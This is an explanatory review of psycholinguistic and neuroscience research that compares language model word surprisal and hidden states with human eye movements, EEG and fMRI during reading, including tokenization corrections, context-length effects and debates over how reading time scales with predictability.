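# Comparing language models with human brain activity during reading: what word predictability shows and what it leaves open about model internals

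## What is being compared: word predictions, eye movements and brain responses

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Human readers also anticipate upcoming words, at least to some degree. They spend less time looking at a word that the sentence has made likely, and their brains respond less strongly to it. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use the probabilities from language models to predict these responses word by word. Neuroscientists also use the activity inside the models to predict brain activity.

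Before researchers had good language models, they measured a word's predictability with the cloze task. Participants see the beginning of a sentence, such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a", and supply the word they think comes next. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who produce it. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, review some forty years of work with this measure. They trace the eye-movement evidence back to two experiments by Ehrlich and Rayner, in which readers skipped high-cloze words more often and looked more briefly at those they did not skip.

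Cloze works badly for unlikely words, and most words in ordinary text are fairly unlikely. After "I purchased a", the word "banana" is more likely than "cassowary", but Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that reliably estimating the difference between two improbable words would take answers from many millions of people. A language model gives a probability for both words at once.

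### From text to a probability for every next token

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers in this field still often use it. Its smallest version is a convenient example.

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes and predicts. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a rare word like "cassowary" is several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text.

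These vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for each token, a weighted average of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it. The weights depend on the text, so the vector for a verb may draw heavily on its subject and hardly at all on the adverb between them. A small network then transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. At the lowest layers, the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself; at higher layers, it reflects more of the context.

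At the top, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token *t*) = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Training adjusts the model's internal weights, over a large amount of text, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Training uses no reading times or brain recordings. Any resemblance to human readers is therefore unintended, which is a large part of why people find it interesting.

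### Surprisal

Researchers rarely use the probability itself. They use its negative logarithm, the surprisal:

surprisal(*w*ᵢ) = −log₂ P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *w*ᵢ is the current word, and the words after the bar are the ones that came before it in the text. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit.

| Probability of the word in its context | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1/8 | 3 bits |
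| 1/1000 | about 10 bits |

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit to its surprisal. A word that is certain to appear has a surprisal of zero, and there is no upper limit. The logarithm spreads out low probabilities, which cloze tests measure poorly. In a cloze test with forty participants, words with probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 would most likely both score zero, but their surprisals differ by more than three bits.

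*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed what is now called surprisal theory, which holds that the time a reader needs for a word is proportional to the word's surprisal. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) derived the same formula from the idea that effort reflects how much a word makes the reader revise their beliefs about the sentence.

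Proportionality is a strong claim, because it implies that going from 1 bit of surprisal to 3 adds as much reading time as going from 8 to 10. The probabilities in the theory are the reader's own, which nobody can observe directly. Hale estimated them with small grammars that attach a probability to each rule, and present-day studies use neural networks. Since both methods only approximate the reader's probabilities, a poor fit is ambiguous. In the seminar slides *Going Beyond “Humanlike”*, Wilcox says that either the theory needs something added to it, or the theory is right and human expectations differ from the model's.

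### What the instruments record

In self-paced reading, a participant presses a key to reveal the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. The method needs no special equipment, but the participant cannot look ahead or go back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) also object that a single button-press time combines several distinct stages of processing.

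Eye tracking records where readers look while the full text is displayed. Their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation), typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds, and then jump to another (a saccade). A jump back to earlier text is called a regression, which is also the name of the statistical technique widely used in this field to analyse the data.

For *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles, sampling eye position a thousand times a second. Half of the participants read normally, without seeing a question about each paragraph beforehand.

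| Measure | Definition | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on a word | 194 ms |
| Gaze duration | Time from first entering a word to first leaving it | 215 ms |
| Total fixation duration | All fixations on the word, including later returns | 307 ms |
| Skip rate | Share of words that the reader never fixates | 36% |
| Regression rate | Share of saccades that go backward | 23% |

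The durations cover only words that somebody fixated, so more than a third of the words contribute no duration at all. The gap between gaze duration and total duration comes from readers returning to words that they had already left, and it accounts for about 30% of the looking time on a fixated word. (The share of backward jumps varies between studies; Wilcox gives 10 to 20% as the usual range.)

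Researchers tend to interpret the early measures as signs of recognising a word and the later ones as signs of fitting it into the sentence. Timkey and colleagues therefore separate the time readers spend on a word before moving on from the time they spend when they turn back. The division is imperfect, because difficulty with one word often increases the time spent on the next. To account for this effect, called spillover, researchers usually include the properties of the previous word or two in their analyses.

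Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp and can follow changes over milliseconds. The response to a single word is very small compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers align many recordings to the moment a word appears and average them. The result is called an event-related potential. The most relevant one here is the N400, a negative deflection that begins about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it with sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks", where the last word produced a larger N400 than "butter" did. They later found that even among sensible endings, the N400 shrinks as cloze probability rises.

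Wong and colleagues point out that faces, numeric symbols and environmental sounds also evoke the N400, and that it looks more like a default response to anything potentially meaningful than a measure of failed predictions. A predictability effect also doesn't prove that the reader predicted anything, since a word that suits its context may just be easier to process once it arrives. In the best-known attempt to settle this, DeLong and colleagues used the sentence about the breezy day and reported that the N400 already varied at the article, "a" or "an", before the reader had seen "kite" or "airplane". Several later studies failed to replicate the effect on the article. Predictability is therefore a safer term than prediction. It is a property of the word in its context, and surprisal measures it whether or not readers forecast particular words.

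The N400 also peaks rather late to explain how long readers look at a word, because by 400 milliseconds their eyes have usually moved on to the next one. Most brain-imaging experiments avoid this problem by showing words one at a time in the middle of a screen, for 400 to 1,000 milliseconds each. This keeps the responses to neighbouring words apart, but it prevents skipping and rereading, and the slow pace may encourage people to guess ahead deliberately. Fewer studies record eye movements and EEG together during normal reading. In these studies, cloze probability has its familiar effects on both, although the brain responses to successive fixations overlap.

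Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is slower still, because it measures neural activity indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Gomez, Polimeni and Lewis (2024), in *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI*, describe the blood response as a filter that blurs rapid changes, because neural events unfold over milliseconds and the blood response over seconds. The signal peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*.

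In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), participants read twelve-word sentences at 400 milliseconds per word while the scanner took one image every two seconds, so each image spans five words. The blood response to the first word peaks at roughly the moment when the twelfth disappears. Analysts have to model this delay before they can relate the signal to individual words, and a single standard delay will not suit every voxel. Gomez and colleagues measured responses in the visual cortex while varying the contrast of a flickering pattern. When the cycle shortened from twenty seconds to five, some voxels kept close to 25% of their response, and others kept less than 18%.

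fMRI's advantage is that it shows where in the brain activity occurs. Gao and colleagues located the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language, by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "gowled" and "tror". The voxels differed from person to person, but within each person the same ones responded whether the task was to press a button, remember a word or answer a question about the content.

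These areas respond to written, spoken and signed language, and many fMRI studies have people listen to a story instead of reading one. In *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, 34 participants listened to an hour-long narration against a background of competing sounds. Unlike a reader, a listener cannot skip a word or go back to one, the speaker sets the pace, and the sound drives part of the brain's response. Results from listening are relevant to how people understand language in general, but they apply to reading only to the extent that the two work alike.

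### One number per word, or thousands

This research uses language models in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose GPT-2 processes the sentence "He spread the warm bread with butter".

A surprisal study keeps only one number from the language model for "butter", the word's surprisal in bits. The researcher tests whether adding this number to the word's length and frequency improves predictions of gaze duration or the N400. The researcher estimates a single slope for the word's own surprisal, and surprisal theory predicts in advance that higher surprisal means more effort.

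A hidden-state study uses the model's vectors directly. For the same word, that means 768 numbers at one layer or 9,216 across all twelve, and larger models have thousands at every layer. The researcher fits an encoding model, a regression that gives each number its own weight for each voxel, and then tests it on brain data not used in the fitting. The result of this test is called a brain score. With so many weights and no theory to dictate their values, the regression can use anything in the vectors that happens to vary with the brain signal, even something as simple as a word's position in the sentence.

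If surprisal fits well, the model's output resembles readers' expectations, at least in which words are more predictable than others and by how much. If hidden states fit well, a weighted sum of their values can recover part of the brain's response. In principle, either could fit well without the other.

Papers in this field call both kinds of fit "alignment". Oh and Linzen use the word for the match between model probabilities and reading times, and Timkey and colleagues use "human-model alignment" in the same sense. The word here means a statistical correspondence between a model and human data, not, as in AI safety, that an AI system acts in accordance with human goals.

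A model may match human data closely without working as a reader does. Wilcox advises caution because people have bodies, learn language by dealing with other people and rely on fallible memories, whereas a language model often learns from text alone and has perfect memory over a limited stretch of it. Levy gives a more formal reason. Under surprisal theory, two systems that assign the same probabilities to words make the same predictions about difficulty, however different their internal workings, so even a perfect fit to reading times could not distinguish them. Hidden states come from inside the model, but researchers compare them with brain responses using weights fitted by a regression. This leaves open what a good fit can show about what happens inside the model.

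## How a language model's output becomes one number per word

To compute surprisal, a researcher feeds the model the text that the participants read and, at each position, looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, ignoring the probabilities of all other tokens. The model doesn't generate any text. Because GPT-2's predictions depend only on earlier tokens, one run gives these probabilities for every position in the text.

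A language model gives a surprisal for every token, but eye-tracking data give reading times for words. The mismatch is small in ordinary English. Nair and Oh (2026) report in *Clozing the Gap* that GPT-2's tokenizer split between 2% and 6% of the words in three sets of reading materials. The mismatch is larger in Japanese. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) used gaze durations for phrases that averaged 3.4 tokens each.

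When a word has several tokens, the usual practice is to add up their surprisals. The probability of the whole word is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. GPT-2 splits "matron", for example, into "␣mat" and "ron", where ␣ stands for a space. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "I was a" the model gives "␣mat" a probability of 1/1024, and that after "I was a mat" it gives "ron" a probability of 1/2:

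surprisal(matron) = −log₂(1/1024) − log₂(1/2) = 10 + 1 = 11 bits

Some studies use only the surprisal of a word's first token instead of summing the surprisal of all its tokens. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, compared the two methods using several sizes of GPT-2 and Llama. The sum fitted reading times better, especially the early eye-tracking measures, and they conclude that readers predict whole words rather than fragments. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the few words that have more than one token, and the first token of "matron" is a poor guide to how likely the whole word is anyway.

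### Where the space is counted

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) uses this example to show that simple addition goes wrong. GPT-2 attaches the space between two words to the front of the second one. The probability of "␣mat" is therefore the probability that the next word begins with that token, whether the word turns out to be "mat" or "matron". As a result, "mat" can never get a lower probability than "matron", even after "I was a", where "mat" makes much less sense. The probabilities of all possible words can also add up to more than one, because the sum counts the probability of "matron" once for itself and again as part of "mat".

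The missing penalty is added to the next word instead. In "I was a mat in France", the token "ron" is very likely after "mat", completing "matron", which lowers the probability of "␣in". The word "in" therefore gets a high surprisal that should be assigned to "mat".

By contrast, a person who sees "mat" on the screen in a self-paced reading experiment knows that the word is over. In normal reading, people can usually see the next space before their eyes reach it.

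Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same error at about the same time, and both teams proposed essentially the same correction:

P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × P(a new word starts next | context and word) / P(a new word starts next | context)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that after "I was a mat" the chance of a new word starting is only 1/16 and the chance of "␣in" is 1/64. Suppose also that a new word is practically certain to start everywhere else in the example.

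| Word | Tokens simply added | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "matron" | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| "mat" | 10 bits | 14 bits |
| "in", after "mat" | 6 bits | 2 bits |

The correction moves four bits from "in" back to "mat" and leaves their total unchanged. It requires the probabilities of all tokens that could start a new word, but no retraining or extra run of the model.

Pimentel and Meister report that the affected models include the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral, and that the studies containing the error include some of their own earlier papers. When they corrected it, surprisal fitted reading times slightly better. The gain was significant for only a few individual models, but it was consistent across models in four English datasets. Oh and Schuler instead got a poorer fit, and suspect that the two teams' regressions used different baseline predictors. The effect is small either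 way, and the earlier conclusions that Pimentel and Meister rechecked still held.

The correction can matter more for particular words, especially where a comma is likely. Oh and Schuler looked at garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a grammatical analysis that a later word rules out. In one of them, GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma after "room", but the next word is "turned". Simple addition includes the surprisal from the missing comma in the total for "turned". GPT-2's surprisal already predicted too small a slowdown on the words that follow, and the correction makes the predicted slowdown even smaller.

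### How much text the model receives

GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens of context, but researchers can give it less, and for some time shorter contexts seemed to predict reading times better. Kuribayashi and colleagues started with all the preceding words in the sentence and cut them down to the last word or two. They measured surprisal's predictive power, which is how much a regression's fit improves when surprisal is added to baseline predictors such as word length. With the shorter context, predictive power on English gaze durations rose by about a third for the largest GPT-2 and did not change for the smallest English models. One explanation is that readers forget earlier words, while a transformer still has access to all of them.

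However, that study never gave a model more than the current sentence. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 context lengths from 1 to 1,023 tokens on four English datasets. In most of them, the fit had a small peak at two to four tokens and then got worse, which agrees with the earlier result. It improved again beyond about twenty tokens and was best at roughly 500 to 1,000. The exception was the Provo corpus, whose passages average 60 tokens.

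Part of the benefit comes from knowing who the text is about. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl", a reader takes the girl to be Sue, and this affects what they expect next. Kajikawa and colleagues used pronouns to replace all mentions of any person or thing mentioned more than once in the preceding text, and computed the surprisal of the original words. Predictive power at the longest context fell by between 16.5% and 42.4%, depending on the dataset and measure. As a control, they replaced a similar number of tokens from mentions of things that appeared only once, and outside Provo this mostly reduced predictive power less. The altered texts are odd English, which may account for some of the loss, but the control texts are at least as odd.

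*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found no advantage for short contexts in Spanish. The standardised effect of surprisal on total fixation time fell steadily from 0.073 with twenty preceding words to 0.050 with three.

A long context can also make surprisal a poor predictor of reading times. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) studied people rereading a text. When the model's context included the first copy, the model gave nearly every word a surprisal close to zero, probably because it could copy the earlier text, and those values didn't predict reading times at all. The readers evidently didn't remember the text word for word.

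### Which model, and whether it has been tuned

Most of these studies use GPT-2 (often the smallest version) or Pythia. Pythia is a family of open models in many sizes, with copies saved at different points in training, so researchers can vary size and amount of training separately. Pythia's training text is also public, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) uses it to count how often short word sequences occur. Other studies use open models such as OPT, Llama and Falcon.

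The preference for small, old models is partly based on evidence. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, chose models of about GPT-2's size because of such reports. They object to treating models as interchangeable, although the final probabilities of their GPT-2 and Pythia models correlated at 0.92.

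The strongest models are closed, so their developers run them on their own servers and decide what users get back. Researchers need the probability of a specific word, even a very unlikely one, which a chatbot's written answer doesn't provide. Correcting for spaces also requires a large part of the probability distribution. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, could get surprisals from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but they left these models out of part of their analysis because OpenAI's interface didn't return probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Hidden-state studies are even harder to do with closed models because they require access to the model's internal activity.

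Developers usually train such models further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This instruction tuning changes the probabilities. Kuribayashi and colleagues left out the first word of every sentence, partly because at that point tuned models tend to predict the start of a reply, such as "Sure, here is my answer".

They compared 26 models, some tuned and some "base" models trained only to predict text. Tuning had no consistent effect on the fit to reading times, and the fit of the Falcon models improved somewhat. But tuning made most of the models worse at predicting text. For one Llama 2 model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) rose from 76 to 153 on newspaper text. Among base models, those with higher perplexity tend to fit reading times better, so the rise in perplexity should have improved the tuned models' fit. In 32 of 34 comparisons, the tuned models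 fitted worse than the trend among base models would predict for their perplexity.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also tried instructions, including one that told the model that people predict words badly and make careless errors. Some wordings helped, but small base models still did better. Asking a model how hard a word would be to process worked worse than using its probabilities.

### Cloze probability beside model surprisal

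The cloze task measures human expectations directly but coarsely. With about forty answers per word, as in the Provo corpus, the lowest score above zero is 1/40, a surprisal of 5.3 bits. A score of zero would mean an infinite surprisal, which no regression can use, so researchers must assign a small probability to words that nobody produced. Nair and Oh added one to the word's count and 200 to the total. With forty answers, every word that nobody produced then gets 1/240, or 7.9 bits, whether it is slightly unusual or absurd.

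Collecting more answers would help, but *Prediction as a basis for skilled reading* points out that people also tend not to offer unlikely words, so their answers understate how expected those words are.

Nair and Oh compared how well cloze and surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 predict six reading measures. GPT-2 surprisal predicted the four eye-tracking measures better, and adding cloze did not significantly improve the predictions. The two predictors did not differ significantly on the two self-paced reading measures, and neither predicted them well.

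Other comparisons are less one-sided. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, used some of the same sentences and found that cloze best predicted first fixation duration. Model estimates did especially well on eye movements when the analysis ignored spillover from earlier words. When it included spillover, people's ratings of how predictable each word was were the best predictor. Nair and Oh had good reason to leave spillover out, since one of their datasets has cloze answers for only one word per sentence, but doing so may have favoured GPT-2. Liu and Mei found that cloze carried information that model surprisal missed. Szewczyk and Federmeier (2022), in *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, found that cloze fitted the N400 response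 to fairly expected words better than GPT-2 did.

The two measures also agree only moderately. On more than 3,000 sentence openings, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that three small models had rank correlations with cloze of at most 0.45. Agreement was worst for unlikely words, perhaps partly because cloze estimates for those words rest on so few answers.

To find out why GPT-2 did better on eye movements, Nair and Oh took away some of its advantages, one at a time:

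- **Resolution.** They drew as many random words from GPT-2's predictions as there were human answers, and counted them as if they were cloze responses.
- **Near-synonyms.** They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and gave each token the probability of its whole cluster, so that "couch" and "sofa" could come out equally likely.
- **Rare words.** They kept GPT-2's probabilities for frequent tokens only, and gave all the others the same tiny value.

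Each change made the fit significantly worse. With fewer samples, GPT-2 no longer beat cloze, so much of its lead seems to come from finer measurement rather than from more human-like predictions. The tests overlap, though, since a sample of forty words will also miss most rare words and many near-synonyms.

Nair and Oh also leave open whether readers' expectations distinguish "couch" from "sofa", or one rare word from another. They allow that GPT-2's probabilities may track reading times for reasons unrelated to human-like prediction. They would like larger cloze studies, and timed ones, because people taking a cloze test can think for as long as they like.

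## Fitting surprisal to reading times

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words take longer than common ones. Since rare words are also harder to predict, surprisal would correlate with reading time even if readers ignored the context. Researchers therefore fit two regressions to the same reading times, one without surprisal and one with it, and measure how much surprisal improves the predictions.

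### Two regressions

The regression without surprisal is the baseline. It typically has terms for a word's length, its rarity and its position in the text:

RT(*w*ₜ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · length(*w*ₜ) + *b*₂ · rarity(*w*ₜ) + *b*₃ · position(*w*ₜ) + error

RT is the reading time of the word at position *t*. Rarity is the negative logarithm of the word's frequency in a large collection of text, which is the surprisal the word would have without context. Position matters because people often speed up as they read a text, and surprisal tends to fall as the model receives more context. Without a position term, some of the speed-up could look like an effect of surprisal.

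The other regression has the same terms plus surprisal. Both usually repeat their predictors for the previous word or two, to account for spillover. With two previous words, surprisal contributes three terms:

RT(*w*ₜ) = baseline terms + *c*₀ · surprisal(*w*ₜ) + *c*₁ · surprisal(*w*ₜ₋₁) + *c*₂ · surprisal(*w*ₜ₋₂) + error

Studies differ in the details. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, use these three surprisal terms and include length and rarity for all three words, but no position term. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, leave out the first two words of each sentence because they lack the earlier words that the spillover terms need. They also leave out the last word because readers may pause there to make sense of the whole sentence.

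An extra term almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, even if it is pure noise, so the fairer test uses new data. Wilcox and colleagues divided the words into ten parts, fitted both regressions to nine of them and tested them on the tenth, and then repeated this until each part had served as the test. For every held-out word, a regression gives a bell curve centred on the reading time it predicts. The better the prediction, the higher the curve at the time that readers actually took. Predictive power is the average difference between the logarithms of the two heights:

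Δ = (1/*N*) Σₜ [log *f*(RTₜ | with surprisal) − log *f*(RTₜ | baseline)]

A positive Δ means that surprisal helped predict reading times. On held-out data, Δ can be negative when the extra terms have fitted noise. Yoshida and colleagues apply the same formula to the data they used to fit their regressions, which slightly overstates how much surprisal helps.

### From bits to milliseconds

Predictive power measures how much surprisal helps predict reading times. The coefficients, in milliseconds per bit, measure how much longer people look at a surprising word. *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading* (Shain, 2024) gives the example of "cauldron", which is unexpected after "She purchased a" and much less so after "She stirred the boiling".

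Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "cauldron" a probability of 1/65,536 in the first context (16 bits) and 1/64 in the second (6 bits). Suppose also that a word's own surprisal costs 3 milliseconds per bit, and the previous word's surprisal costs 1:

slowdown on "cauldron" = 3 × (16 − 6) = 30 ms

slowdown on the next word = 1 × (16 − 6) = 10 ms

The word is the same in both sentences, so its length and rarity cancel out. A thousandfold difference in probability produces a difference of thirty milliseconds, about 14% of the average gaze duration in the OneStop data.

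### Results in English and ten other languages

The slope in the example is realistic. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) analysed two large sets of English reading times: eye movements from ten people reading newspaper articles (the Dundee corpus) and self-paced reading times from 35 people. They estimated word probabilities with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it. Reading time rose with the negative logarithm of probability over six orders of magnitude, at a rate that Wilcox and colleagues give as 3.75 milliseconds per bit. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 bits, so reading times for the most and least predictable words differed by roughly 75 milliseconds.

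For ten years, nearly all the evidence came from native English speakers reading English. Wilcox and colleagues extended the test to Dutch, Finnish, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, with English for comparison. In each language, between 29 and 54 people had read translations of the same twelve encyclopedia-style articles. The researchers computed surprisal mainly with mGPT, a multilingual model similar in design to GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also trained two models from scratch for each language, one on all the Wikipedia text in their collection and one on only about 30 million tokens.

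Surprisal from mGPT significantly predicted gaze duration and total fixation duration in all eleven languages. The results for first fixation duration were less consistent, as one would expect if the earliest stage of reading a word depends little on context. The models trained on 30 million tokens gave weaker results, though mostly in the same direction.

| Measure, for gaze duration | Range across the eleven languages |
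|---|---|
| Slope for the word's own surprisal | 2 to 4 ms per bit |
| Slope for the previous word's surprisal | 0 to 2 ms per bit |
| Predictive power with mGPT (Δ) | 0.012 to 0.040 |

The surprisal of the word two positions back had no obvious effect on reading time. Spillover from the previous word was smaller than in Smith and Levy's analysis of the Dundee corpus, where it was about as large as the effect of the current word's surprisal.

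Predictive power was highest in Russian and Dutch and lower in Spanish, English and Hebrew. The amount of training text doesn't seem to explain this, because a similar ranking appeared among the models trained on 30 million tokens. The type of language doesn't seem to explain it either, since predictive power was high in Italian but not in Spanish, a close relative. Calling the effect universal would be premature, because seven of the eleven languages are Indo-European and each of the other four families is represented by only one language.

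Skipping probably accounts for some of the slope of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit. Wilcox and colleagues averaged each word's reading time over all participants and counted a skipped word as zero. Readers skip predictable words more often, so a lower average can mean that people looked at the word for less time or that fewer people looked at it.

A concurrent study of the same eye-tracking data, by De Varda and Marelli, was less favourable, finding no significant effect of surprisal on gaze duration in four of twelve languages, including English. They used mBERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. Wilcox and colleagues object that a reader has barely seen the words to the right, so these are not the probabilities that surprisal theory is about. The objection seems fair, and it shows how much the result can depend on the kind of model.

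Readers may also plan some of their reading time before they know what the next word is. To test this, Wilcox and colleagues computed the contextual entropy at each position, which is the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. If only two words are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Replacing surprisal with entropy mostly made the predictions of gaze duration worse. Using entropy alongside mGPT's surprisal improved the predictions in eight languages, but significantly in only three. Any such planning accounts for much less of gaze duration than the response to the word itself.

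### The shape of the relation

In this debate, "linear" can mean linear in surprisal or linear in probability, and these are competing accounts. If reading time is linear in surprisal, as the theory holds, then it is logarithmic in probability, and halving a word's probability always adds the same amount of time. If reading time is linear in probability, the added time depends on how far the probability falls, so halving a small probability adds less time than halving a large one. Wong and colleagues explain that the two accounts' predictions differ most for very unpredictable words. The table uses invented slopes of 3 milliseconds per bit for the surprisal account and 60 milliseconds between impossible and certain for the probability account.

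| Fall in probability | Slowdown if linear in surprisal | Slowdown if linear in probability |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | 3 ms | 30 ms |
| From 0.1 to 0.05 | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| From 0.01 to 0.001 | 10 ms | 0.5 ms |

Shain and colleagues link these shapes to different explanations of why predictable words are easier to read. If readers prepare likely words in advance, the benefit should be proportional to the word's probability. A word with a probability of 0.01 would then get almost as little preparation as one with a probability of 0.001. If reading time instead reflects how much readers must revise their interpretation, the effect of probability should be logarithmic or steeper.

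If the curve steepened as surprisal rose, each additional bit would add more reading time than the last, and text with unevenly spread information would be harder to read. Suppose two words carry 10 bits between them. If the added time is proportional to surprisal, the total is the same whether the words split the bits 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. If it grows with the square of surprisal, the even split adds 50 units of time and the uneven one adds 82. Some linguists believe that speakers and writers spread information evenly over a sentence, and a steepening curve would give speakers and writers a reason to do so.

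Shain and colleagues tested the shape on six sets of English data, using several language models and a form of regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines. Shain describes the data sets:

| Data set | Method | Readers | Material | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced reading | 35 | Short passages | 136,907 |
| Dundee | Eye tracking | 10 | Newspaper articles | 408,439 |
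| GECO | Eye tracking | 14 | An Agatha Christie novel | 374,179 |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 178 | Ten stories and non-fiction texts | 1,013,377 |
| Natural Stories Maze | Maze | 95 | The same ten texts | 97,527 |
| Provo | Eye tracking | 84 | 55 short passages | 213,224 |

Shain and colleagues' results supported a logarithmic effect of word probability on reading time, which means that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. Nearly half of the observations come from one experiment, and the Dundee data come from only ten people, but the results agree across three quite different tasks, including the Maze task, in which participants choose at each step between the real next word and a wrong one.

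The main evidence that the effect on reading times is linear in probability, rather than logarithmic, comes from a large self-paced reading study by Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), which used carefully controlled sentences instead of ordinary text. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, in the entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. That attempt, by Buggy and colleagues (2026), used eye tracking and found a logarithmic effect, so it failed to replicate the original result. Because the method differed, the original finding might still hold for self-paced reading, but Shain and colleagues' data also include a great deal of self-paced reading.

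A steeper curve is harder to rule out. Hoover and colleagues reported one in 2022, especially for their best models, such as GPT-3. Wilcox and colleagues compared straight and curved regressions in all eleven languages, and the curved ones never predicted gaze duration significantly better, although the English curve bent upward slightly. However, their test could easily miss a mild curve, because the texts have only about 1,500 to 3,000 words per language and contain few very surprising words, where a bend would be easiest to see.

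The shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time may also depend on the model. If a stronger model assigns higher probability to rare words but readers still slow down for them, the same slowdown corresponds to fewer bits, and the curve gets steeper at the high-surprisal end. For models of GPT-2's strength, a straight line is a good approximation.

### Word frequency as a rival explanation

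The baseline includes word rarity as a precaution, but under surprisal theory rarity should make no difference once surprisal is accounted for. On this view, "cauldron" takes longer to read than "beer" after "She purchased a" only because it is less predictable there. The competing view is that readers have to retrieve each word from memory, and that rare words take longer to retrieve however predictable they are.

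Psychologists have tested whether word frequency affects reading times only through predictability, using sentences that vary the two separately. If it does, frequency should stop mattering when the context makes a rare and a common word equally likely. Most of these experiments found that frequency mattered about as much in predictable contexts as in neutral ones, and Staub, in a 2015 review, took this as support for two separate processes. Shain is wary of this evidence because it rests on failures to find an interaction between frequency and predictability, typically with 20 to 40 participants reading isolated sentences.

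Shain therefore went back to the six data sets, with surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 and word frequencies from 6.5 billion words of similar web text. Half of the data served for fitting, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test. Instead of fixed spillover terms, the analysis used a neural network to estimate how the effect of each word fades over time. Counting the different eye-tracking measures separately, there were eleven comparisons:

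| Question | Yes, significantly |
|---|---|
| Does surprisal improve predictions that already use frequency? | 9 of 11 |
| Does frequency improve predictions that already use surprisal? | 10 of 11 |
| Does the effect of one depend on the level of the other? | 1 of 11 |

So the effects of word frequency and predictability are separate and add together. They also follow much the same time course, both fading over half a second to a second. This is evidence against the idea that readers start from frequency and use the context only later.

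This counts against surprisal theory only if GPT-2's probabilities are close to the reader's own. Readers forget, and a reader who has forgotten part of the context should have expectations somewhere between GPT-2's and those based on word frequency alone. Adding frequency to the regression would then move GPT-2's surprisal toward the reader's, even if retrieval from memory took no extra time.

If forgetting is the explanation, surprisal computed from only the previous word should also help, since it too lies between the two extremes. Shain found that it did across all the data sets combined, but not in most of them individually. Goodkind and Bicknell had reported a similar result for the Dundee corpus in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021). *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* found that frequency and one-word-context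 surprisal correlated more strongly with reading times in the Provo corpus than surprisal from longer word sequences did. But those are plain correlations that don't control for word length, and common words tend to be short. The evidence leans toward forgetting, but it does not rule out that rare words take longer to retrieve regardless of how predictable they are.

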